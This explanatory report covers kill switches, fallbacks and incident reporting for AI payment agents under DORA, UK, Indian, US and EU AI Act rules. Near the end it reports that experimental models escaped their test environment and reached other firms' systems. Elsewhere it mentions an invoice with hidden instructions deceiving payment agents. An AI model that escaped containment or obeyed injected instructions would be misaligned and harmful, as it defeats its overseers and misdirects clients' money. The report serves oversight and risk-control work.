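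A bank with fewer clients could reach the same result through the share of transactions. If an agent handles all of a service's payments and they arrive evenly around the clock, a halt of 2 hours 24 minutes affects 10% of the day's payments. If they arrive evenly over an eight-hour working day, 48 minutes is enough. Whether a halt during working hours is a major incident therefore often depends on the two-hour limit.

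Now suppose a fallback takes over after 20 minutes and clears the delayed payments almost at once. At the same rate as before, the halt affects about 16,000 clients, or 0.8%. If no other threshold is met, the bank logs the incident but doesn't have to report it, even if the agent stays off for two days.

The speed of the fallback matters because the classification regulation counts downtime until the service is back to its earlier level and the firm has delivered any delayed work. A fallback that works 20% faster than payments arrive needs 100 minutes to clear a 20-minute backlog, bringing the downtime to two hours. One that works 10% faster needs 200 minutes, for a total of 3 hours 40 minutes. If the slower fallback handles payments in order, clients who pay while it is catching up also have to wait. That could affect about 179,000 clients and make the incident major after all.

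A short halt can also cause a long delay if it comes just before a daily deadline. The EBA's *Service Downtime* (2023) records a supervisor's question, asked under the payment rules that preceded DORA, about a two-hour incident around the cut-off for same-day payments. Under the classification regulation, a 30-minute halt that pushes payments into the next working day could count as downtime until those payments go out. If the delay breaks a legal deadline, the incident may also meet the reputation threshold.

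The duration of an incident is a separate measurement that runs until the firm resolves the incident. If the agent stays off for two days, the bank must decide whether the incident ended when the service recovered or when the agent restarted. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) (the reporting regulation) requires firms to report when they resolved the incident and when they addressed the root cause. This suggests an incident can end before the firm has repaired the agent. Even if the bank counts both days, the incident in this example meets only one threshold.

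A firm must treat repeated halts that are not major individually as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the test. It must check for such patterns every month. Microenterprises and the smaller firms that follow DORA's shorter list of duties are exempt.

Suppose an outdated supplier list halts the agent three times in four months, for 50 minutes each time, and each halt affects 40,000 different clients. Together, the halts add up to 2 hours 30 minutes of downtime and 120,000 clients, which would make them a major incident. However, the regulation doesn't specify how to add up the figures. If each halt affected the same 40,000 clients, the bank could reasonably count them once, and the halts would no longer meet the client threshold.

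This rule gives firms another reason to avoid false halts. With a trigger of three denials in a row, the bank with 500 agents had about seven false halts a day, each costing €500. If they all count as incidents with one root cause, such as a badly chosen trigger, their total cost would pass €100,000 in about a month. The bank would then need to meet just one more DORA threshold to have a major incident. With the CUSUM trigger, false halts would cost about €23,000 in six months.

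### Is an automatic halt "unplanned"?

These thresholds apply only if the halt is part of an ICT-related incident. Under DORA, such an incident can be one event or several linked ones. It must be "unplanned by the financial entity", compromise the security of the firm's systems and harm its data or services. A bank that designed the halt, chose the threshold that triggers it and tests it every quarter could argue that the halt was planned.

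On this view, an automatic halt resembles scheduled maintenance because the bank decided in advance to interrupt the service under certain conditions, and the software worked as intended. The halt also protects the bank's systems. A single denial isn't usually an incident, so it may seem odd to treat a halt that prevents a thousand bad payments as one.

The opposing argument is that the halt was unplanned, because the bank planned only the mechanism and nobody there decided that payments should stop at 10:00 on that Saturday. DORA's definition of an incident also includes linked events, so the fault and the halt it triggered can form one incident. DORA takes its definition of security from NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and that definition includes keeping services available. A halt can therefore compromise security in the legal sense even while it prevents further damage.

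The classification regulation measures downtime the same way regardless of who caused it. This supports the second argument but doesn't settle the question, because the regulation measures the size of an incident and can't make a planned event count as an incident.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) describes an outage that was also partly accidental and partly deliberate. On 27 February 2025, a storage fault stopped T2, the euro area's system for large payments, for about ten hours. The operators switched to a second site and ran thorough integrity checks before they resumed payments. The reported length of the outage includes the time spent on those checks. However, the outage began with a hardware failure, so it doesn't show how the authorities would treat a false halt of a healthy agent.

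The authorities do not appear to have answered the question directly. Their report repeats the definition without explaining "unplanned". The root causes it lists are malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human error and external events, with no separate category for a protective stop. The EBA has received a question on whether individual phishing attacks are reportable, but it does not concern a firm's own safeguards.

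The second reading is more convincing for most automatic halts. It would also be strange if a bank could avoid reporting an outage just by routing it through a kill switch. Different kinds of stop still need different treatment:

| Stop | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A scheduled test that ends on time | Planned, so not an incident |
| A scheduled test after which the agent fails to restart | An incident once the disruption goes beyond the plan |
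| An automatic halt of a faulty agent | An incident, together with the fault, if it harms data or services |
| A false halt | An incident if it disrupts the service, because the trigger misfired |
| A manual stop as a precaution, with no fault found | Unclear |

The last case is difficult because a person who stops an agent after reading about a flaw in its model chooses when to stop it, which makes the stop closer to a planned one than an automatic halt is. But clients lose the same service, often with no more warning. Until the authorities clarify this, a bank should apply the thresholds to any such stop that it did not schedule in advance.

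### Harm before the halt and harm from it

A faulty agent causes some harm before the halt, and the halt causes more. The bank should record the two harms separately but normally add them together when it applies the reporting test, because the fault and the halt are linked events.

Suppose the faulty agent makes 400 calls before the trigger stops it, losing an average of €150 on each, or €60,000 in total. The halt then costs another €45,000 in overtime and compensation for late payments. The combined cost of €105,000 exceeds €100,000, although neither amount does alone.

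The bank can't subtract recovered money from the total. If it compensates customers for €120,000 of wrong payments and recovers €110,000 the next day, it still counts €120,000. The cost of staff time clearly spent on the incident also counts, even if the firm had budgeted for it, according to an EBA answer that the European Supervisory Authorities cite. The cost of improvements made after the incident, such as building a better trigger, doesn't count.

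A slow trigger mainly increases an incident's costs and duration. In the running example, the faulty agent has cost €100,000 after about 67 minutes. The three-denial rule often takes longer than that to halt it, while CUSUM almost always takes less.

An incident's duration also starts when the fault occurs, whereas downtime starts when the service becomes fully or partly unavailable. If an agent makes one wrong payment an hour for three days before anyone notices, and a ten-minute halt then fixes the fault, the incident has lasted more than 24 hours with hardly any downtime.

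An agent may damage data by changing a customer's record wrongly, and a halt may damage it by leaving a payment half-written in the ledger. The damage meets the data threshold only if it also harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet its regulatory requirements. Hundreds of wrong balances might do that, but a few entries that staff correct within minutes probably wouldn't.

Recording the harm before and after the halt separately helps the bank decide what to fix. The bank needs a faster trigger if most of the harm came before the halt and a better fallback if most came afterwards.

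### The reporting clock

Once a firm classifies an incident as major, the European Commission's reporting regulation sets three deadlines:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | Within 4 hours of classification and 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident | What happened, how the firm discovered it, which criteria it met, and whether a continuity plan is active |
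| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed | When the incident began, which processes it affected, and any temporary measures |
| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report | Root causes, how the firm resolved the incident, costs, and any money recovered |

The firm must also update the intermediate report when normal activities resume. For an automatic halt, the trigger's log should supply much of the initial notification, including the time of detection.

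Suppose the bank in the Saturday example classifies the incident as major at 13:00. It must send the initial notification by 17:00 that day. If it sends it at 16:00, the intermediate report is due by 16:00 on Tuesday.

When a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, some firms can report by noon on the next working day. Banks, central counterparties, trading venues and other firms that NIS2 classes as essential or important can't use this extension for the first two reports. Supervisors can also withdraw it from other significant firms. A small payment institution might therefore have until Monday noon to send a notification that a bank must send on Saturday afternoon.

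A firm that can't meet a deadline must tell its supervisor before the deadline passes and explain why. If it classifies an incident as major more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, it has four hours from the classification to report. A firm that classifies an incident after ten hours must therefore report by hour 14, and one that classifies it after 30 hours must report by hour 34. The 24-hour limit shortens the deadline only for classifications made between hours 20 and 24. Delaying classification on purpose is still risky, because the initial notification includes the time of detection and the supervisor can ask about the gap.

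#### When only a machine has noticed

The reporting regulation doesn't define when a firm becomes "aware". Suppose the trigger fires at 03:00 on Saturday, but nobody reads the alert until 09:00 on Monday. The 24-hour deadline falls at 03:00 on Sunday if the software's detection counts as awareness, but 54 hours later, at 09:00 on Tuesday, if a person has to know.

The drafting history partly supports the second reading. The European Supervisory Authorities' *CP on draft RTS and ITS on major incident reporting under DORA* (2023), a consultation paper, proposed a limit of 24 hours after detection, but the final regulation refers to awareness. The classification regulation also distinguishes detection from awareness when it describes firms that "become aware" that an incident began before they detected it. However, the final wording matches NIS2, so the change may not have been meant to give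 firms more time.

The safest approach is to start the reporting clock when the alert reaches the person on duty, whether or not that person opens it. DORA requires firms to alert staff automatically and to deal with alerts outside working hours, so a supervisor is unlikely to accept that a firm was unaware of a halt because nobody had read the alert. Accepting this would also let firms gain time by leaving alerts unread.

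The exception for late classification reduces the practical difference. If staff read the alert on Monday at 09:00 and classify the incident at 10:00, the four-hour rule makes the notification due at 14:00 on either reading. A supervisor would probably criticise the two days in which nobody responded.

#### One incident, several reports

The same event can trigger duties under other laws. If a hijacked account agent leaks customers' records, the bank may have to notify the data protection authority as well as its financial supervisor. DORA leaves those duties in place, according to the preamble to the classification regulation. According to Vixio, the EBA has clarified that significant banks do not have to duplicate their incident reports under DORA.

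In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports under several EU laws, including DORA, NIS2 and data protection law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. At the end of 2026 the portal is still a proposal, so firms still need their existing reporting channels. The European Supervisory Authorities planned a separate IT tool for 2026, which national supervisors would use to pass on the reports they receive. It doesn't replace firms' own filings.

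### What firms reported in 2025

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, the first year under DORA, or an average of 0.18 per firm, according to the authorities' report. Banks accounted for more than 60% and payment firms for another 16%. The total excludes about 15% of the incidents firms had notified, because they had not submitted final reports on them by 5 February 2026.

About half of the incidents (51%) involved system failures and 10% were related to cybersecurity, though firms could select more than one type. In 29% of cases, the incident originated with a third party, such as a technology supplier. If a supplier's faulty model made agents halt at forty banks, each bank would have to assess the effect on its own service. Under certain conditions, the supplier could file one combined report for them.

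The two criteria that incidents met most often were duration and downtime, and the effect on clients, counterparts and transactions. A long halt without a fallback would usually meet both. About 16% of incidents met the reputation threshold, and about a third had a cross-border impact.

Many major incidents did little visible harm. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. One possible reason is that a small firm can pass the 10% threshold with few clients affected. A payment firm with 6,000 clients passes it when a halt affects 601 of them. Firms reported no costs for almost 40% of incidents, but the authorities suspect that some left out staff time they should have counted.

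The report doesn't count automatic halts or incidents involving software agents, so it can't show how often firms report using a kill switch. In ESMA's announcement of these figures, *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the authorities urge firms to strengthen their cybersecurity because of highly capable AI tools, but don't discuss faults in firms' own agents.

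### Do reporting duties discourage cautious halts?

In some cases, a firm could avoid having to report an incident by leaving a suspect agent running. Suppose a bank suspects a mild fault that costs €1,000 an hour. Leaving the agent running for another 12 hours would cost €12,000 and cause no downtime. Halting it without a fallback could meet the downtime and client thresholds in little more than two hours. If the fault cost €90,000 an hour, waiting would be a much worse choice, because the costs alone would meet a threshold after 67 minutes.

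The incentive is probably stronger after the halt has started. An operator 1 hour 50 minutes into a halt knows that restarting in the next ten minutes might avoid a report. That is a bad reason to restart an agent before anyone has found the root cause, which could then lead to a second incident. A fallback that has already cleared the backlog removes most of this pressure.

The 2025 figures are only weak evidence either way. Firms reported many incidents that affected few clients, which suggests that they don't hide every minor problem. But the figures can't show how many halts firms avoided or cut short. Supervisors could check firms' incident logs. If the two-hour limit affects decisions, an unusual number of halts should end just before it.

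Reporting an incident is also less serious than failing to contain one. The authorities state that the number of incidents is not in itself a measure of risk. But a firm that leaves a faulty agent running to avoid a report may breach its duty to prevent further damage. A bank can reduce that temptation by letting the operator halt an agent without considering whether the halt must be reported. Someone else should classify the incident, and the usual checks before a restart should apply even if the two-hour limit is minutes away.

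## Stopping an agent while keeping the service running: rules outside DORA

A kill switch that stops one bank's system could also hold up payments across the financial system. Some members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts convened by the Bank of England and the FCA, raised this objection on 9 February 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record it in one sentence, without naming the speakers or explaining how the problem would spread.

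A halt at one bank would most likely affect others by leaving them short of cash. Banks fund much of the money they send with payments they receive the same day. Suppose a large bank normally sends and receives €1 billion an hour. If a halt stops its outgoing payments but not its incoming ones, after 30 minutes it holds €500 million that other banks expected to receive, and some of them may have to delay their own payments. Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when damaged communications kept Bank of New York from sending many payments while it continued to receive them.

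The objection is a good argument against halting an important agent with nothing to replace it, but a weaker one against having a kill switch, because a faulty agent left running also sends money to the wrong places. Firms can address this by designing the fallback along with the halt.

### What can replace the agent

An employee who needs three minutes for each payment can make 20 an hour, so a bank would need 30 employees to match a payment agent that handles 600 an hour. If the bank has only six trained employees, they can make 120 payments an hour, and the backlog grows by 480 for every hour the agent is stopped.

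That may still be enough if staff make the most urgent 120 payments first. If one payment in eight is urgent, such as wages or a house purchase, staff have 75 urgent payments an hour and can make them all. They need a way to identify those payments without the agent, such as a due time that the bank records when each request arrives. They also need their own access to the payment system, because the halt revokes the agent's credentials.

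A simpler rule-based program can take on more of the work, for example by paying only established suppliers whose invoices exactly match a purchase order and a delivery note. If 70% of payments qualify, the program makes 420 payments an hour and leaves 180 for the six employees, so the backlog grows by only 60 an hour. But the program probably relies on the same supplier list and permission check as the agent, and an error in either could stop both. It also sends money without approval, so it too is a software agent and needs its own money cap and kill switch.

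A second supplier's agent could in principle handle all 600 payments, but it might fail too or lack the capacity. Consortium members noted that shared dependencies can make systems fail together even when the underlying models differ. For instance, an invoice with hidden instructions might deceive both agents. Members also discussed how having computing capacity concentrated in a few companies could limit firms' ability to respond to a disruption. If a large supplier fails, its customers will all turn to the same few alternatives, so a bank that depends on one of those alternatives should reserve capacity in its contract.

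The replacement agent also needs a trigger based on its own normal denial rate. Sending 5% of payments through it every day would provide about 720 payments for measuring that rate, and would reveal an expired credential before the agent is needed in an emergency.

In a June 2026 speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyber disruption, and cited Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme as a precedent. This would help if a bank lost its core systems, but it is far too large a step for a single halted agent.

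### India's draft: a switch and a fallback

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises the country's banks and many of its other lenders, published draft guidance on 24 June 2026 that calls for both a kill switch and a fallback. The RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* covers 11 kinds of institution. Under the draft, these institutions should have "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements" for AI models. Their continuity plans should cover all models that fail, get worse or become unavailable, with fallbacks such as manual intervention, substitution and back-up arrangements. Contracts for models from outside suppliers should provide for continuity and exit.

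However, the two provisions are in separate chapters and neither refers to the other. A bank could buy a switch and plan for a model breaking down without planning for a deliberate halt. The sensible reading is that a halted model counts as unavailable, so the continuity plan should cover it. The final guidance could make this explicit with one added sentence.

The draft's definition of a model includes decision rules, and even a spreadsheet if a bank uses it to set loan rates. A payment agent with fixed rules would therefore probably need a fallback. It might not need a kill switch, because that provision applies only to AI models, a term the draft doesn't define.

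Greater autonomy counts towards an AI model's risk rating, which guides how much continuity planning the model needs. Banks should also account for decision fatigue among the people overseeing a model, and periodically review their interventions and near misses. A log of false halts would be useful evidence for that review.

The draft sets no time limit for a halt or for starting a fallback, and it doesn't require halts to be automatic or reported to the RBI. It uses "should" throughout, and the RBI's binding directions prevail where the two conflict. Comments were due by 24 July 2026. The RBI (2026) still listed the draft on its consultation page in early September and does not appear to have issued a final version since.

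Chartis Research's *The RBI's Enterprise-wide MRM Principles* says that the RBI goes further than American and European regulators, partly because of the kill switch. That is fair for the American banking agencies but too strong for the EU, which already requires kill functionality in algorithmic trading by law. The RBI's draft would cover many more uses of AI, but with less legal force.

### How long a British bank can leave a service down

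The UK's operational resilience rules require a firm to identify its important business services, such as letting customers make payments, and to set an impact tolerance for each one. This is the longest disruption the firm judges tolerable, and the firm can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible circumstances. The rules don't require a kill switch for a payment agent, but they limit how long the payment service can be down after a firm uses one.

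Suppose the tolerance is four hours and the bank has no fallback. The agent normally makes 600 payments an hour and can make 750 at most. A one-hour halt leaves 600 payments waiting. After the restart, the backlog shrinks by at most 150 payments an hour, so the agent needs four more hours to catch up. If the bank counts the disruption until the backlog is gone, it can halt the agent for only 48 minutes. If it counts the longest delay to any single payment, and processes payments in order, the halt can last four hours. A bank should decide which measure it uses before it sets the tolerance.

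A tolerance limits the disruption to the service, so the agent can stay off for weeks if the fallback keeps up with demand. The tolerance also does not oblige a bank to restart a faulty agent. Under the FCA's guidance on the rule, firms generally should not stay within a tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients. An operator three and a half hours into a halt should therefore not restart an agent that might still be sending money to the wrong people.

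This differs from DORA's two-hour downtime threshold, which is the same for every firm and only helps decide whether a firm must report an incident. British firms set their own limits but must be able to meet them, and the FCA expects firms to tell it when they don't. More detailed British incident-reporting rules take effect in March 2027. The industry body UK Finance (2026) expects the Bank of England and the PRA to consult on managing cyber and technology risks, which could bring British rules closer to DORA's level of detail.

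### Breeden's question and Bailey's call

An impact tolerance applies to one firm's service, whereas Breeden's suggestion of a halt for faulty AI models concerns a whole market. She presented it as a question for research. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulated markets to find out which design features make AI agents herd, meaning they all buy or sell together. Breeden said the work could also explore whether markets that use agents are already resilient enough, and whether agents' goals could include public policy aims.

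Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected that charge in April and pointed to its simulations and scenario analysis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

A halt aimed at faulty AI would be harder to design than the price-triggered halts that exchanges already use. An exchange can detect that a share has fallen 10% without knowing why, but it can't tell whether a faulty model sent the orders. European trading rules require firms to mark orders that an algorithm generated, but the mark doesn't show whether the algorithm uses AI. A price-triggered halt would still interrupt a meltdown caused by faulty AI, although it would also stop everyone who was trading sensibly.

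Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch on 30 September 2026 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). He seems to have meant something broader than a trading halt. *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) summarises his view that people must understand and control powerful AI before turning to regulation. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he wanted rigorous testing of the most advanced models. Such a switch would presumably act on a model wherever it runs. It would need to be far more selective than a bank's own switch, because stopping a widely used model would also stop every healthy agent that depends on it.

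In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee took a more gradual approach. Business Quarter reports that the committee thinks AI agents still have a limited role in systemically important functions, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The article doesn't mention a market-wide kill switch. The committee also warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner wanted. A kill switch is a poor remedy for that problem, because stopping a customer's agent that is working properly would keep the customer from their own money.

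### When many firms halt at once

Kill switches that protect individual firms can leave a market with too few buyers and sellers if they activate at the same time. Market makers are firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. When one halts, fewer buyers remain and the next sale pushes the price down further. That can take other market makers past their own loss limits.

Suppose ten market makers trade a share, and each will buy 10,000 shares for every cent the price falls. Three halt once the price has fallen 10 cents, four at 20 cents and the last three at 50 cents. To keep the example simple, they check their limits only after each sale. Someone then sells a million shares three times:

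| Sale | Market makers still buying | Price fall from this sale | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Second | 7 | 14 cents | 24 cents |
| Third | 3 | 33 cents | 58 cents |
| Fourth | 0 | No buyers | |

Without the halts, the first three sales would have lowered the price by 30 cents in total. Every firm's switch worked as designed, and each firm limited its own losses.

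Something like this happened in American markets on 6 May 2010, during the flash crash. The SEC and the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found in their joint report that many firms' automated systems paused when prices moved sharply. With so few buyers left, some shares traded at a cent. In the futures market, an automatic five-second halt gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. A halt that applies to all traders stops the selling as well as the buying, which a market maker's own kill switch can't do.

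This supports Breeden's interest in market-wide guardrails, though the programs of 2010 were not language models. AI could make simultaneous halts more likely if many firms rely on the same model or copy the same default thresholds. The Bank of England warned in November that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, has also warned that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

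A market maker can reduce the danger by restricting its agent in stages, for example by quoting smaller amounts before withdrawing completely. Spreading out different firms' thresholds also helps, but no firm can arrange that alone because it doesn't know its competitors' thresholds. Supervisors could collect them confidentially and look for clusters. None of this justifies keeping a plainly faulty agent in the market, such as Knight Capital's router, which kept trading when the market would have been better off without it.

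### American guidance and what banks do anyway

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised their joint guidance to American banks on model risk. They excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers the statistical models that banks use for purposes such as estimating credit losses. It probably doesn't cover a payment agent with fixed rules, because the agent carries out instructions without estimating anything.

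Other rules fill some of the gap. Under non-binding joint guidance from 2020, the largest banks should set a "tolerance for disruption" for their critical operations, much like the British impact tolerance. A separate, binding rule requires banks to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. The incident doesn't have to be an attack, so a halt that cuts off a large share of customers could qualify. None of these rules requires a bank to have a kill switch for a payment agent.

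Some banks are building such controls anyway. In July 2026, it emerged that experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and gained access to systems at other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. Several banks then set up teams to examine their own systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that banks are limiting what their agents can reach and improving their ability to spot and stop harmful activity. One of them said banks now also cap how long an agent can work, store passwords and records where agents can't reach them, and prepare backup plans in case they have to shut an agent down.

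The evidence for the backup plans comes from one unnamed source, so it is hard to know how common they are. They also address the Consortium's objection better than the other parts do.

A limit on working time is a crude automatic halt triggered by the clock. It can stop a faulty agent even when the fault produces no errors or denials. If the faulty payment agent from the earlier examples makes 600 calls an hour and loses €150 on each, a one-hour limit caps the loss at €90,000. The cap holds only if somebody checks the agent's work before the next session, because otherwise the fault may continue when the software starts a new one.

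### The stop function in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The halt must leave the system in a safe state. A manual stop can satisfy this requirement without an automatic trigger.

The list of high-risk uses includes two that are specific to finance:

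- assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them credit scores, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance

The payment agent is therefore not high-risk, even though it can lose money much faster than a credit-scoring system. The account agent isn't high-risk either, unless the bank also lets it decide whether a customer can afford an overdraft. The Act concentrates on harm to people's health, safety and rights, and someone wrongly refused a loan may need that protection more than a bank that has paid the wrong supplier.

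These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. From then on, a bank that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. The Act thus ties the decision to stop directly to a duty to report, which DORA does not do. The Act doesn't require the bank to keep lending while the system is off, but DORA's continuity duties may.

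### The rules side by side

| Rules | Stop required? | Continuity required? | Figure set? | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Yes in effect, but it can be manual | Yes | None for the length of a halt; more than two hours' downtime counts towards reporting | Major incidents |
| UK resilience rules | Not specifically | Yes, within the impact tolerance | Each firm sets its own | Serious incidents and missed tolerances |
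| India's draft | Recommended for AI models | Recommended for all models | None | None in the draft |
| US banking rules and guidance | Not specifically | Expected of the largest banks | Largest banks set their own tolerance; 36 hours to report | Serious computer incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes, from December 2027 | No | None for the length of a halt | Serious incidents, and suspensions because of a risk |

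None of these regimes sets a denial threshold or a maximum length for a halt. A bank that operates in all four places could meet most of their requirements with one design, provided it measures how long the service is disrupted and sends the results to the right authority.

### Rules for any technology or rules for agents

Technology-neutral rules apply whatever kind of software a firm uses. Their main advantage is that they cover a wrong payment whether a language model or a fixed rule sent it, since the harm to customers is the same. Knight Capital's router contained no AI, so a rule limited to AI agents would not have covered the best-known failure in this field. Neutral rules also avoid arguments over definitions, which the British and American surveys of AI agents have already shown are hard to settle. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* said that firms'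 own risk management and ordinary supervision could help to control AI, including agentic AI, in banks' core decisions.

The case for specific rules is that general duties leave out too much detail. DORA does not tell a bank to count denials, or to block the payment queue as well as the agent. Breeden told the Sintra forum that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". A report carried by the exchange operator Euronext called this a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. Some members of the Consortium argued that long-standing principles such as consumer protection apply to any technology. But the group working on novel, high-impact uses of AI thought predefined circuit breakers might be appropriate for some of the riskier ones.

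Specific rules can also go out of date or push firms towards the wrong control. In the earlier example, halting after three denials in a row took nearly two hours on average to stop a faulty agent, though a law requiring that trigger would have looked sensible. The American agencies avoid that mistake by leaving agents out of their guidance, but banks then have to guess what an examiner will expect.

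RTS 6 falls between the two. It applies the same limits to a fixed formula and a language model, and it specifies the controls but lets the firm set most of the numbers. A similar rule for payments could cover every program that sends money without a person's approval. It could require a way to stop the program and its queued payments, a cap on the money at risk, and a tested fallback. The firm would choose the thresholds but have to show its supervisor the evidence for them.
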